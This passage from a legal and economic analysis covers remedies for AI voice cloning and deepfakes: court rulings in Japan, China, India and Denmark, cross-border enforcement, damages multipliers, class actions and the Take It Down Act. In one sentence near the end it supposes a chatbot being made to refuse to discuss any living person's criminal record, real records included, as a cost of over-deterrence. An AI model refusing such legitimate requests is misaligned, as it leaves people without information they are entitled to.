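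Other courts are less strict. France's highest civil court held in 2010 that punitive damages are acceptable in principle if they are proportionate, and Italy's took a similar position in 2017 on enforcing foreign awards. English judges can award "exemplary" damages when a defendant calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation. In 1972 the House of Lords upheld £25,000 in exemplary damages, on top of £15,000 in compensation, against a publisher that had libelled a naval officer in a book about a wartime convoy. The same rule would cover a company that sold a clone of an actor's voice after calculating that it would earn more than the actor could claim, provided the actor could first establish a wrong that English law recognises.

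In the EU, regulators do most of the punishing. A data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's accuracy principle. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €40 million, all of which would go to public funds.

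## What courts in Japan, China, India and Denmark can order

Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda took TikTok to court over videos that use what he says is a clone of his voice. On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court recognised the right he relied on but ordered no remedy. He could not claim a fixed sum under American law or compensation under European data protection law.

### Japan: a new right and no order

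Tsuda sued the company that operates TikTok because the uploader was anonymous. Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* reported that he demanded the deletion of at least 188 videos, posted between July 2024 and September 2025, that earned an estimated ¥500,000 to ¥750,000 a month. He does not seem to have asked for money. The account was called "Nanami", the name of a character Tsuda plays, and its videos told urban legends in a deep voice like his. TikTok answered that this was a generic male voice and that the uploader had trained the software on a friend's voice.

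Judge Aya Takahashi held that a voice, like a portrait, is a symbol of someone's personality, so using a performer's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, according to the Associated Press story in WGAU's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). But Takahashi dismissed the claim because the account and its videos were gone before the ruling. 박 (2026), in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*, a South Korean report drawing on the Nikkei newspaper, says the claim was dismissed because no legal interest in the case remained.

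Press reports differ on what Takahashi decided. The Associated Press story implies that the judge found the account had infringed Tsuda's rights. Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026) says the court never decided whether the videos infringed Tsuda's rights or contained a clone of Tsuda's voice. The second reading fits the outcome better, since a judge who dismisses a deletion claim because nothing is left to delete need not settle either question. Tsuda's lawyer said the ruling made both sides look victorious.

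A claim for money would not have failed for this reason, because it concerns what the videos earned while they were online. But Tsuda would have needed to identify the uploader, and TikTok said it no longer held the account's data. Japanese courts can order a platform to disclose information about an anonymous uploader, but not always as much as the victim wants. In Courts of Japan's *発信者情報開示命令の申立てについての決定に対する異議の訴え事件* (2025), a person whose video somebody had copied onto TikTok asked for more data than an earlier decision had allowed, and the Tokyo judges upheld that decision. A victim in Japan should therefore ask for the data, and for its preservation, before asking for deletion.

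Deletion is a realistic remedy if the post is still online. In *投稿記事削除請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2025), the court ordered X Corp. to remove four posts, three over reputation and one over copyright, and to pay the costs. Getting money from a platform is harder. In *損害賠償等請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2026), a film company claimed ¥74.9 million from X Corp. over users' posts and lost in August 2026.

### What the Tokyo ruling would be worth in money

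Japan has no statute on voices. Judges apply general tort law and a 2012 Supreme Court ruling in a case brought by the pop duo Pink Lady. That ruling limits publicity claims to uses aimed solely at exploiting a person's power to attract customers, such as selling the likeness itself, putting it on goods to make them stand out, or advertising with it.

A panel of scholars and lawyers explained how this applies to AI in the Justice Ministry's *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会 取りまとめ報告書* (2026), almost eight weeks before the Tsuda judgment. The ministry wants lawyers and businesses to treat the report as guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026), but judges are free to disagree with it. The panel counts narration, audiobooks and AI cover songs among the typical infringing uses of a voice. Unless customers are misled, human impressionists normally do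 not infringe, because audiences come for their skill. Bette Midler's successful American case concerned such an imitator, hired by an advertising agency.

The panel offers two ways to calculate the loss, both borrowed from copyright law:

- The victim can ask the court to presume that the loss equals what the uploader earned. For this the victim has to show that the videos did some damage, for example by drawing viewers away from the victim's own channel.
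- The victim can claim the fee that the two sides would have agreed if they had settled the price after the infringement.

Under the second method, the fee should be higher than one agreed beforehand, because a user who has already been caught is in a weak position to bargain. German judges are suspicious of prices agreed after an infringement for the same reason.

If the reported income held steady, the Nanami account earned between ¥7.5 million and ¥11.25 million over its 15 months, or roughly $47,000 to $70,000. Tsuda could have claimed that sum only if he proved that the voice was his and that he had suffered a loss. A licence fee would probably have been easier to prove, since he sells his voice for a living.

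These earnings also cast doubt on a much larger estimate. 박 reports that a Japanese non-profit that defends publicity rights found more than 40,000 posts with unauthorised voices, viewed 335 million times, and put the economic loss at ¥3 billion to ¥4.5 billion. That is about ¥9 to ¥13 a view. The Nanami videos averaged 1.47 million views each, or some 276 million in total, so they earned about ¥0.03 to ¥0.04 a view. The non-profit may have counted the fees that actors would have charged, which can far exceed advertising income, but a court would want to know how it reached a figure per view more than 200 times higher.

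Someone who is not famous has a narrower claim. A separate right protects everyone against careless use of their face or voice, whether or not the uploader makes a profit, but it normally leads only to compensation for distress. The Justice Ministry panel thinks a performer whose voice is used for sexual audio could claim compensation for distress under this right as well as for financial loss, because the two harms are different.

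In the panel's view, a company that charges for a generator and advertises how easily it produces a particular kind of celebrity likeness would also infringe publicity rights itself. A court could order it to stop, and it might have to pay damages jointly with the users. Selling a dataset built around one actor's voice for others to train on could also be unlawful. The members could not agree on whether training alone infringes, but they accepted that a court can intervene in advance when a developer is training a model to imitate that actor. This approach covers more sellers than the American NO FAKES bill, because a company can make celebrity imitation a selling point without naming anyone in particular.

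### China: two of five companies pay

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies its rules on portraits to voices too. Article 1182 bases compensation for financial harm on the victim's loss or the infringer's gain. If neither can be determined and the parties can't agree on a sum, the court sets one based on the circumstances. The Code allows compensation for serious emotional distress. Victims can also demand an apology, which Chinese courts routinely order.

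The leading AI case began when a voice artist, whom the court called Yin, heard her voice in videos she had never recorded and traced it to a text-to-speech app. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court had to divide responsibility among five companies.

| Company | What it did | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Hired Yin to record audio, owned the copyright and passed the recordings on | Pay 250,000 yuan together with the software company |
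| Software company | Made the synthetic voice from one of the recordings | Pay as above, and apologise |
| Cloud platform | Sold the synthetic voice as a service | Nothing |
| Reseller | Bought the service for the app's operator | Nothing |
| App operator | Offered the voice to the public | Apologise, but pay nothing |

The media company argued that it owned the recordings, but the judges held that copyright in a recording does not include permission to build an AI voice from the speaker. They also found that ordinary listeners could recognise Yin, because the software closely matched her tone and manner of speaking. Neither side could prove an exact loss or gain, so the court considered the market value of similar products and how much people had used this one when it set the 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

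Only the companies at fault had to pay, which is the main difference from Germany. The app operator owed no money because it had bought the voice through normal channels and had no reason to suspect a problem. The Berlin YouTuber had to pay even though he said he had bought the clone of Manfred Lehmann's voice. The Chinese approach gives buyers less reason to ask about consent, and the two firms that could have asked Yin bear the whole cost. This seems fair when those firms are solvent and easy to find, as they were here.

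In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in 2025, promotional videos used the AI-made face and voice of an education expert called Li to sell parenting books. A company selling the books had to pay about 120,000 yuan, even though someone else had posted the video, because it profited from the video and should have checked it.

In an earlier case, Chinese judges also held an app company liable for what its users uploaded. Users of its AI companion app had created a character with the name and picture of a well-known television host. The company said it had only provided the technology, but the court disagreed because the company's software organised the characters and encouraged users to train them. The court awarded the host 183,000 yuan for financial loss and 20,000 yuan for distress.

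A game studio has won as well. An AI voice service has to pay miHoYo, the Chinese company behind *Genshin Impact*, about $112,000 for reproducing the voices of 63 of the game's characters, according to a headline shown alongside Amber V (2026), *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*. That is less than $1,800 per character. Because the studio brought the claim, the voice actors would get money only if their contracts gave them a share or they sued separately.

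### India: fast orders against unknown people

India has no statute on publicity rights. Its High Courts have derived such a right from constitutional privacy, passing off, trade marks and performers' rights. Celebrities usually ask for an interim order, often without the defendants present, and a judge can grant it within days.

In 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order barring the defendants in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh from using his name, voice and likeness. The defendants included services that let customers convert any recording into his voice. Justice R.I. Chagla held that offering such a tool without permission violates a celebrity's personality rights. The court also counted in Singh's favour that he had chosen for years not to endorse brands. It awarded no money because the order was interim.

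Many of these suits also name unidentified people as defendants, under the placeholder "John Doe" or its Indian equivalent, "Ashok Kumar". In 2023 the Delhi High Court made an order against such defendants for the actor Anil Kapoor, covering his name, image, voice and a catchphrase. These orders work because platforms and domain registrars are normally also defendants, and they can remove the listed links and hand over the account holders' details. Some judges let the celebrity add links later without a new lawsuit. Since February 2026, Indian rules have required platforms to act on a court's takedown order within three hours, down from 36.

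None of the orders over AI imitations appears to have led to damages so far. Claimants cannot collect from a defendant they cannot identify, and once the links are gone, a celebrity has little reason to spend years on a trial about money. Claimants often drop the damages claim to get a final order sooner. In the closest older case, from 2010, the Delhi High Court awarded only 100,000 rupees, then a little over $2,000, to the company that managed the singer Daler Mehndi. The defendant was a shop selling dolls that looked like him and sang his songs.

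In 2025 the married film stars Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued Google and others for about $450,000 over AI videos on YouTube and the risk that other AI models will train on those videos. A judgment on that claim would be the first real guide to how Indian courts value a digital replica.

A fast order against unnamed people can remove a parody before its maker knows about the lawsuit, and a small creator is unlikely to hire a lawyer to get it restored. The Indian system also favors people who can afford to sue in a High Court. A nurse whose voice appears in one advertisement has the same right to privacy as a celebrity, but the commercial part of the claim depends on fame.

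### Denmark: a right for everybody, if parliament enacts it

Abbas and colleagues found that remedies for victims have become more common in new rules around the world since 2023. As part of this trend, Denmark's culture ministry published a draft amendment to the Copyright Act in 2025 that would prohibit publishing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's face, voice or body without consent. The amendment would protect everyone, famous or not, until 50 years after death, and give performers a similar right over imitations of their performances. Satire, parody and social criticism would normally remain lawful.

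The government wanted the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026. It probably did not, because Denmark held a general election in 2026, and an election ends any bill that parliament has not passed. Anyone planning to rely on the new right can check the official gazette, Lovtidende, to see whether it is in force. There is no leading Danish judgment on a cloned voice.

Under the draft Danish law, the person imitated could require the uploader and the platform to remove the imitation. They could also claim compensation under the ordinary Danish rules, but the draft sets no fixed sum, so they would have to prove a loss or a reasonable fee. A platform that ignores valid complaints also risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act, though the victim would receive none of it.

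The draft's main advantage over the older law is that a claimant would not have to prove that the imitation advertised anything or damaged her reputation. A private person with no market for her voice could therefore get an imitation removed much more easily, but her compensation would stay about the same.

### One narrator in seven legal systems

Suppose a narrator known to history podcast listeners charges €300 a video. A channel clones her voice for 20 videos without her permission and earns €9,000 from them. An accountant attributes a third of this to the voice, and one publisher cancels a €1,000 job because the narrator now seems to be everywhere. Her loss is €1,000, the licence fee for the 20 videos is €6,000, and the channel's profit from her voice, ignoring costs, is €3,000.

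| Place | Loss | Licence fee | Profit | Fixed sum | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes, the usual measure | As a presumed loss | No | Yes, while the videos are up |
| China | Yes | As evidence for the judge's estimate | Yes, instead of loss | No | Yes |
| India | Only after a trial | Possible, but untested for AI | Only after a trial | No | Yes, often within days |
| Denmark, under the draft | Yes | Probably | Perhaps as one factor | No | Yes |
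| United States | Yes | Yes, as market value | Depends on the state | $750 in California, none in New York | Yes against the channel; the platform may be immune |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes, instead of loss or fee | No | Yes |
| England | Only with false endorsement | Only with false endorsement | Only with false endorsement | No | Only with false endorsement |

The claim in the English row is the weakest, because a narrator has to show that viewers would think she took part or gave her approval. A channel may defeat that claim by labelling the voice as artificial. The label would not help the channel against a publicity rights claim in Japan if the voice still drew the audience.

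In Germany, the narrator would probably ask for the €6,000 and would need evidence of her usual rate. A Chinese court could award a similar amount without precise proof, but only against a defendant who was at fault.

An American claimant would have to overcome a free speech defence, since the voice reads stories and does not sell a product. If courts followed their earlier reading of California's statute, its $750 would cover all 20 videos together. Under the NO FAKES bill, an individual running the channel would owe $100,000 if each video counted as a work, nearly 17 times the licence fee.

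In both India and Japan, claims for deletion and claims for money need different timing. Indian claimants get the videos taken down first and usually don't go on to seek money. A Japanese claimant who waits may find that the channel and its earnings are gone, leaving her only a claim against someone she cannot name.

### Taking a judgment to another country

If the channel's owner lives abroad, a court's order is normally only the start. The claimant has to ask a court where the owner has money or property to recognise the judgment. She would usually need:

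- a final judgment, because most countries won't enforce an interim order or one still open to ordinary appeal;
- proof that the first court had a proper connection with the defendant, such as residence or business there;
- proof that the defendant received the lawsuit in time to answer it, by a method that the defendant's country accepts;
- certified copies and a translation.

The third item defeats many claims against online defendants because they tend not to answer. A claimant who served the papers by email to save a few months may have to start over.

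Some countries' judgments are easy to enforce in certain other countries. Under EU rules that Denmark has joined by agreement, a German judgment takes effect in Denmark without a new lawsuit, whether it awards money or orders someone to stop. India directly enforces money judgments from the higher English courts, but someone with an American, German or Japanese judgment must normally file a new suit in India, based on that judgment, within three years.

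In practice, China and Japan do not enforce each other's judgments. Each enforces foreign judgments only from countries that would enforce its own, and courts in both have found that the other would not. Yin could not have collected her 250,000 yuan from assets in Tokyo. Denmark generally refuses to enforce judgments from countries with which it has no treaty, which rules out most American and Asian judgments.

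The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to reduce these obstacles. It applies between most EU countries and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom. But it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so it would help an actor suing over a broken recording contract more than one suing over a cloned voice.

In the United States, state law governs foreign money judgments, and most states enforce them fairly readily. But a 2010 federal law bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the defendant had as much free speech protection as the US Constitution gives or would also have lost in an American court. The law also covers similar claims about false statements, so a company could try to use it against a foreign judgment for falsely attributing words or acts to someone.

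Foreign deletion orders are even less likely to work in the United States. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year a California federal judge blocked the order's enforcement in the United States, relying on Section 230. If an American platform hosts the clip, a narrator would do better to get an order from a court in her own country and accept that the platform may hide the clip only in that country.

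A claimant who can choose should therefore sue where the defendant's money is, even if the law there offers a smaller sum. A €6,000 German award against a channel owner in Munich may be worth more than a $100,000 American one, because a German court might treat much of the American award as punishment and refuse to enforce that part.

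## Setting the amount when most victims never sue

The narrator who wins €6,000 in Munich may be the only one of the channel's victims to sue. The damages multiplier, which was four in the furniture chain example, is meant to make up for the claims that the other victims don't bring.

### Harm divided by the chance of paying

Let H be the harm done by one wrong, q the share of wrongs that end in payment, and D the award. The rule takes two lines:

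- For each wrong, the firm expects to pay q × D.
- That equals the harm when q × D = H, so D = H ÷ q.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces this idea to the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria in 1766 and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1802, and credits much of its modern influence to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. In one of Craswell's examples, a factory could reduce expected harm by $10,000 by making a possible toxic leak less serious. If it would have to pay for only one leak in four, the change saves it only $2,500 in expected damages, so it won't spend more than that. Multiplying the damages by four restores the full incentive.

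Polinsky and Shavell (1998) applied the rule to American juries in *Punitive Damages*, arguing that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. That test calls for little or no multiplier for PlayVision's advertisement, because LeBron James was likely to find out and sue. It calls for a large one for a voice company that sells clones under invented names, even if the company was only careless. American courts instead look mostly at how blameworthy the defendant was. Calandrillo (2012) thinks this is a mistake, because careless firms that usually escape liability pay too little, while a huge award made only because the conduct was offensive can deter too much and push up prices.

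### Aiming at the gain

An award based on harm works like a price. A firm whose gain exceeds the harm will pay and carry on, and for some wrongs that is the right result. If removing the last false sentence from Google's summaries would cost far more than the harm the sentence does, few people would want Google to remove it.

An award that only covers the victim's loss is a poor remedy when the wrong is using someone without asking. An actor who loses a $400 job to a clone that earns an advertiser $1 million has a right to refuse, and charging the advertiser $400 every time would not protect that right. Here the award should remove the gain, G, so it must be more than G ÷ q, where q is the chance that the defendant has to pay. The gain is also easier to prove than the harm when the harm is humiliation and the defendant keeps good accounts.

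Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, point out that when the harm is much larger than the wrongdoer's gain, even a small underestimate of the gain can make the wrong worth committing if the award is based on the gain. An award based on the harm would still be well above the gain after a similar error. A sensible court would therefore award the harm or the gain, whichever is larger.

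### A thousand imitated people

The figures in this example are invented. A voice service with many lawful uses also lets customers imitate 1,000 real people who never agreed, and each of them loses $4,000. A licence for each person would have cost $2,000, and the firm makes $1,000 profit from each. Safeguards that stop the imitations would cost $1.2 million and end the $1 million profit, so prevention would cost the firm $2.2 million and spare the victims $4 million. Only 50 of the victims (5%) ever win a claim.

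| Measure | Award to each winner | Expected total | Enough to make prevention pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss | $4,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Licence fee | $2,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Claimant's share of the profit | $1,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Fixed sum | $25,000 | $1,250,000 | No |
| Loss × 20 | $80,000 | $4,000,000 | Yes |

The firm breaks even at $44,000 per claim, which is its gain of $2,200 per victim (including the money it saved on safeguards) divided by the 5% of victims who win. If the award is fixed at $25,000 per claim, the firm breaks even when 88 people win, or 8.8% of victims.

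The example also shows why errors about the gain matter so much. If a judge overlooked the money saved on safeguards and counted only the $1,000 profit, the multiplied award would be $20,000. The firm would expect to pay $1 million in total and would keep going. If the judge instead underestimated the harm by a quarter, the award would be $60,000 and the expected total $3 million, which is still enough to deter the firm.

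American constitutional law makes the $80,000 award very hard to get. The most that usually survives is punitive damages of nine times compensation, which would give the claimant $40,000 in all. Fifty such awards come to $2 million, just short of the break-even point. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Utah courts had defended their award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000, but the US Supreme Court was not persuaded. In 2007, in a case about a smoker's death, it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and a multiplier does something very close to that.

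Lawyers' fees reduce the number of winning claimants needed to reach the break-even point. Under the NO FAKES bill, a losing defendant would pay the claimant's reasonable fees as well as its own. If both sides' fees totaled $19,000 per case, a fixed sum of $25,000 would reach the break-even point with only 50 winners. Contested lawsuits often cost more than that, but a firm that settles early avoids most of the fees, so a legislator shouldn't rely on them to make up the shortfall.

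### Where the 5% comes from

Suppose that 25% of the 1,000 victims find out, 40% of those sue, and half of those who sue win and collect, so that 5% of the victims are paid. Doubling any one of the three rates would raise the share to 10%, and at $25,000 each the firm would expect to pay $2.5 million. Prevention would then save the firm money even without a damages multiplier.

The first stage may be the easiest to improve, though most proposals concentrate on the second and third. The firm's logs often show whose names users typed or which samples they uploaded. After finding one imitation unlawful, a court could order the firm to notify the other people it can identify. If all 1,000 victims learned of the imitations and the later stages stayed the same, 200 would win.

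Victims of sexual images have an extra reason not to sue, because a lawsuit under their own names would draw attention to the images. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a federal judge in California had allowed a group of women suing xAI over Grok's images to remain anonymous. The judge found their fears of threats and retaliation reasonable. A ruling the other way would probably have deterred many future claimants from suing.

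### One lawsuit for everybody

In an American class action for damages, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who don't opt out. If the 1,000 people sued as a class and were certain to win, they would recover $4 million for their losses, so the multiplier would be one. Damages based on the licence fee would total $2 million, which is $200,000 less than prevention costs. If the class had less than a 55% chance of winning, the expected award for losses would also be less than the cost of prevention.

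Fixed sums set high because few victims sue become excessive when every victim joins a class action. At $25,000 each, the class of 1,000 would receive $25 million, more than six times the harm. To limit such totals, American consumer credit law caps the total in a class action at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. That cap can easily be too low for a large company.

Class settlements can also let the firm underpay if each person has to send in a form and unclaimed money returns to the firm. The share of victims who send in the form then takes the place of q. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of consumer settlements found a median claims rate of 9%. At that rate, the 1,000 victims would collect $360,000 of their $4 million. A judge who approves a settlement should insist that the firm pay the full amount, wherever the unclaimed money goes.

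A judge must first certify the class, which requires questions that one trial can answer for everyone. In Julia Angwin's proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, for example, one trial could decide whether a product manager knew that the tool displayed real names. But whether listeners recognise a particular nurse's voice has to be decided separately for that nurse. Claims over false statements are the hardest to combine, because each victim has a different falsehood, different readers and a different loss.

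Sign-up terms are another obstacle. Since 2011, the US Supreme Court has upheld arbitration clauses that prevent customers from joining class actions. xAI has asked the court hearing the Grok suit to halt it, and the two sides dispute whether its terms bind the claimants. The claimants' lawyers say xAI produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. One claimant opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Courts are "inconsistent on this issue", the law professor Eric Goldman told KQED. Someone whose voice a stranger uploads to a service she never joined has not agreed to its terms, so this defence mainly helps companies whose victims are also their users.

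An EU directive that has applied since June 2023 requires member states to let approved bodies, usually consumer organisations, seek compensation for groups of consumers. It covers breaches of listed EU laws, including the GDPR, but not national rules on defamation or personality rights. A voice actor complaining about lost work might not count as a consumer. Each country decides who is in the group. Dutch law includes residents unless they opt out, while in Germany each person has to register.

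The difference between opt-in and opt-out systems matters most for small sums. The leaked Facebook data included roughly 6 million Germans, and judges suggested about €100 for each. Germany's main consumer federation has brought a collective action over the leak. At €100 each, Meta would owe €600 million if all of them registered, but €30 million if 5% did. Registering is free in Germany, but many people won't fill in a form for €100, which they wouldn't have to do under an opt-out system.

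### Naming the user and suing for someone else

When the wrongdoer is an anonymous user, q is zero until someone identifies them. In the United States, the victim usually sues a "John Doe" and asks the judge for a subpoena ordering the site to hand over its records. The site may have only an internet address, so the victim needs a second subpoena for the internet provider, which may have deleted its logs by then. A user who hid behind a foreign relay service may be untraceable even if the logs survive.

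Anonymous speech has constitutional protection in the United States, so before ordering a site to identify a user, many judges want the victim to try to notify that user and show some evidence for each part of the claim. These requirements stop a politician from using a weak lawsuit to find out who drew a cartoon, but they also slow down honest claimants, who may lose the logs while waiting. A good compromise is for the judge to order the site to preserve its records on the first day and decide about disclosure later.

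A record label or a union can take over detection. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a label with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. It may already have staff who look for unauthorised copies, and it can combine dozens of artists' claims in one case, as miHoYo did in China for 63 game characters. For those singers, q could be many times higher than for the nurse. But the label may agree to license its whole catalogue to the AI company when a singer would have wanted the clone removed.

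Unions can use the grievance procedures in their collective agreements, which cost a performer far less than a lawsuit but bind only employers that signed the agreements. SAG-AFTRA can use its contract to pursue an advertising agency that fails to pay for a digital replica, but it has no contract with an individual running a channel from home.

### Prosecutors and the Take It Down Act

Public authorities can act for victims who will never sue. The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. A convicted defendant must also compensate victims for their losses, such as therapy costs and lost wages.

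James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, had sent real and AI-made sexual images to former partners, their mothers and a coworker. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) covered his guilty plea in April. He received 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that must reflect his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, since the Act allows much less. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, a survey of the first cases for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that police questioned Strahler, arrested him and served him with a protection order, but that the messages started again three months later.

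The next two cases concerned men who allegedly posted such images in bulk. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon over albums showing about 90 women and Arturo Hernandez over albums showing about 50, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Neither had been convicted at that point. The two prosecutions cover about 140 victims, few of whom would have found it worthwhile to sue a 20-year-old in Texas.

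In June a US judge approved the seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published nude deepfakes of famous women. The seizure followed a tip from Italian police, and French officers arrested a man in Nice, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French investigators counted 14,000 people depicted on the site, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). If 5% of them had sued, there would have been 700 lawsuits in many countries. The warrant required only probable cause to believe that the domains were being used for crime, but it gave the victims no money, and the images could reappear under another domain name.

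So far, prosecutors have chosen to pursue persistent harassers and people with huge audiences. Beck doubts that the Act will do much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a single image. Such a person's chance of prosecution may be even lower than 5%.

The Act's platform rules may change more behaviour. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty and has opened a website for complaints. It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, because they offered no way to request removal. The FTC said each violation can cost up to $53,088, but it does not appear to have filed a case yet.

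If each ignored request counts as one violation, 50 of them could cost $2.65 million, which would be enough to make the firm in the example comply. The agency also doesn't need to estimate q precisely here. Craswell explains that when a firm can avoid all liability by meeting a clear standard, the penalty only has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile, and a larger one does no further harm. The 48-hour deadline is very clear, but what counts as a valid request is less so, and the over-removal objection to the NO FAKES bill therefore applies here too.

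The deadline also starts only after the victim has found the image. If a tool gives a fake nude straight to the user without publishing it, there is nothing to take down. Officials have to use other means against those tools. Beck reports that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores.

### Fines instead of multiplied damages

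In the EU, regulators rather than courts can in effect apply the multiplier. Compensation under the GDPR may not be punitive, so a court cannot raise one claimant's award to account for victims who never sue. A data protection authority can account for them in a fine, because it must consider how many people a breach affected. Victims can complain for free, and one complaint can start an investigation that covers everyone affected.

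Fines can be added to the damages from lawsuits. In the example, 50 awards of $25,000 fall $950,000 short of the amount that would make prevention worthwhile for the firm. If a regulator catches one such firm in four, it would have to fine that firm at least $3.8 million to close the gap. A fine equal to the firm's $1 million profit would add only $250,000 to its expected cost, which is too little to make prevention worthwhile. So regulators need a multiplier too, though a smaller one if they catch more wrongdoers than private claimants do.

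A regulator with few staff and many complaints may take years to decide a case, and may prefer a warning to a fine. A firm acts on how likely it thinks a fine is, so a fine that arrives after the product has been withdrawn does little to deter it at the next launch. Firms could judge the odds much more easily if the regulator investigated a random sample of AI services every year instead of waiting for complaints.

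### Mistakes that a multiplier enlarges

Nobody knows q, the share of victims who win. The number of winning claims is public, at least when the parties don't settle, but the number of wrongs isn't, and only the company's logs come close to showing it. If a judge in the example thought 10% of victims won, the award would be $40,000 and the firm would continue its conduct. If the judge thought 1% did, the award would be $400,000 and the firm would expect to pay $20 million for $4 million of harm.

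The chance of being caught also depends on what the firm does. Suppose a cheap filter cuts the imitations from 1,000 to 500, and with fewer complaints, the share of victims who win falls from 5% to 3%. The number of winners then drops from 50 to 15. At $80,000 each, the firm saves $2.8 million by installing a filter that prevents only $2 million of harm, so it might spend too much on prevention. An award of about $57,000, or 14 times the harm to each victim, would give it the right incentive. Craswell's main objection to the simple rule is that firms that behave worse are usually more likely to be punished, so a single multiplier for all defendants should normally be lower than 1 ÷ q.

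A multiplier increases damages in wrongful judgments by the same factor as in correct ones. Suppose a service earns $2 from each lawful parody of a politician, and a court would mistakenly condemn one parody in 10,000. If the award is $4,000, the expected cost is 40 cents per parody, and the service keeps offering them. If a multiplier of 20 raises the award to $80,000, the expected cost is $8, and the service would do better to stop. Similarly, a chatbot's developer might make it refuse to discuss any living person's criminal record, including real records that voters or employers have reason to know about.

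Bans can have the same effect as large awards. xAI has sued to block Minnesota's new law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Grok and nudification apps, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail on free speech grounds. Multipliers do the most damage to satire and statements about public affairs, and the least where a firm can easily tell lawful from unlawful conduct, as with a fake nude of a private person or a clone sold under a false name.

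Even an accurate multiplier overpays the few who win. Some American states take a share of punitive damages for public funds. Oregon takes 70%, which would leave each winner with $26,800 of the $80,000, still enough to interest a lawyer. The state could use its share to pay victims who never sued, though Oregon's goes mostly to a fund for crime victims generally.

Large awards also attract more claimants. If news of the first $80,000 judgments led 20% of the victims to sue and win, the firm would owe $16 million, four times the harm, because the award assumed that only 5% would come forward. Rhee, in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, objects to the unpredictability of such awards, because rare, very large ones can push a company into financial distress, which has its own costs. A court can prevent the overpayment by setting the total once, at $4 million in this case, and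 dividing it among everyone who claims before a deadline, but only if it hears all the claims.

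## When the defendant cannot pay

Even if a court chooses the right multiplier and hears every claim together, damages may not deter a firm that owns much less than it owes. Suppose the voice service whose customers imitated 1,000 people is a small company worth $1.5 million as a running business, and its owners withdraw the $1 million profit from the imitations as it comes in. Fifty winning claims at $80,000 each, or $4 million in total, bankrupt the company, which costs the owners $1.5 million. Preventing the imitations would have cost them $2.2 million, so they carry on, and they would do the same if the court ordered $40 million.

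### The most a firm can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) derives the general result. A firm spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm h, which exceeds the firm's assets, y.

- Society wants the x that makes x + p(x) × h as small as possible.
- The firm chooses the x that makes x + p(x) × y as small as possible.

The firm therefore takes too little care, and it takes less care the fewer assets it has. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. People with little to lose also start risky businesses that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

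Strict liability, which makes a firm pay whether or not it was careless, does not solve this. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability, a firm with only $30,000 in assets would reduce its expected liability by just 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so it doesn't buy the precaution. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the same firm 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and it buys the precaution. A firm with less than $20,000 would skip the precaution under either rule.

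This advantage of negligence is not certain. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money and not just effort, as most software safeguards do. Victims can no longer collect money that a firm has spent on safeguards, which makes safeguards cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy.

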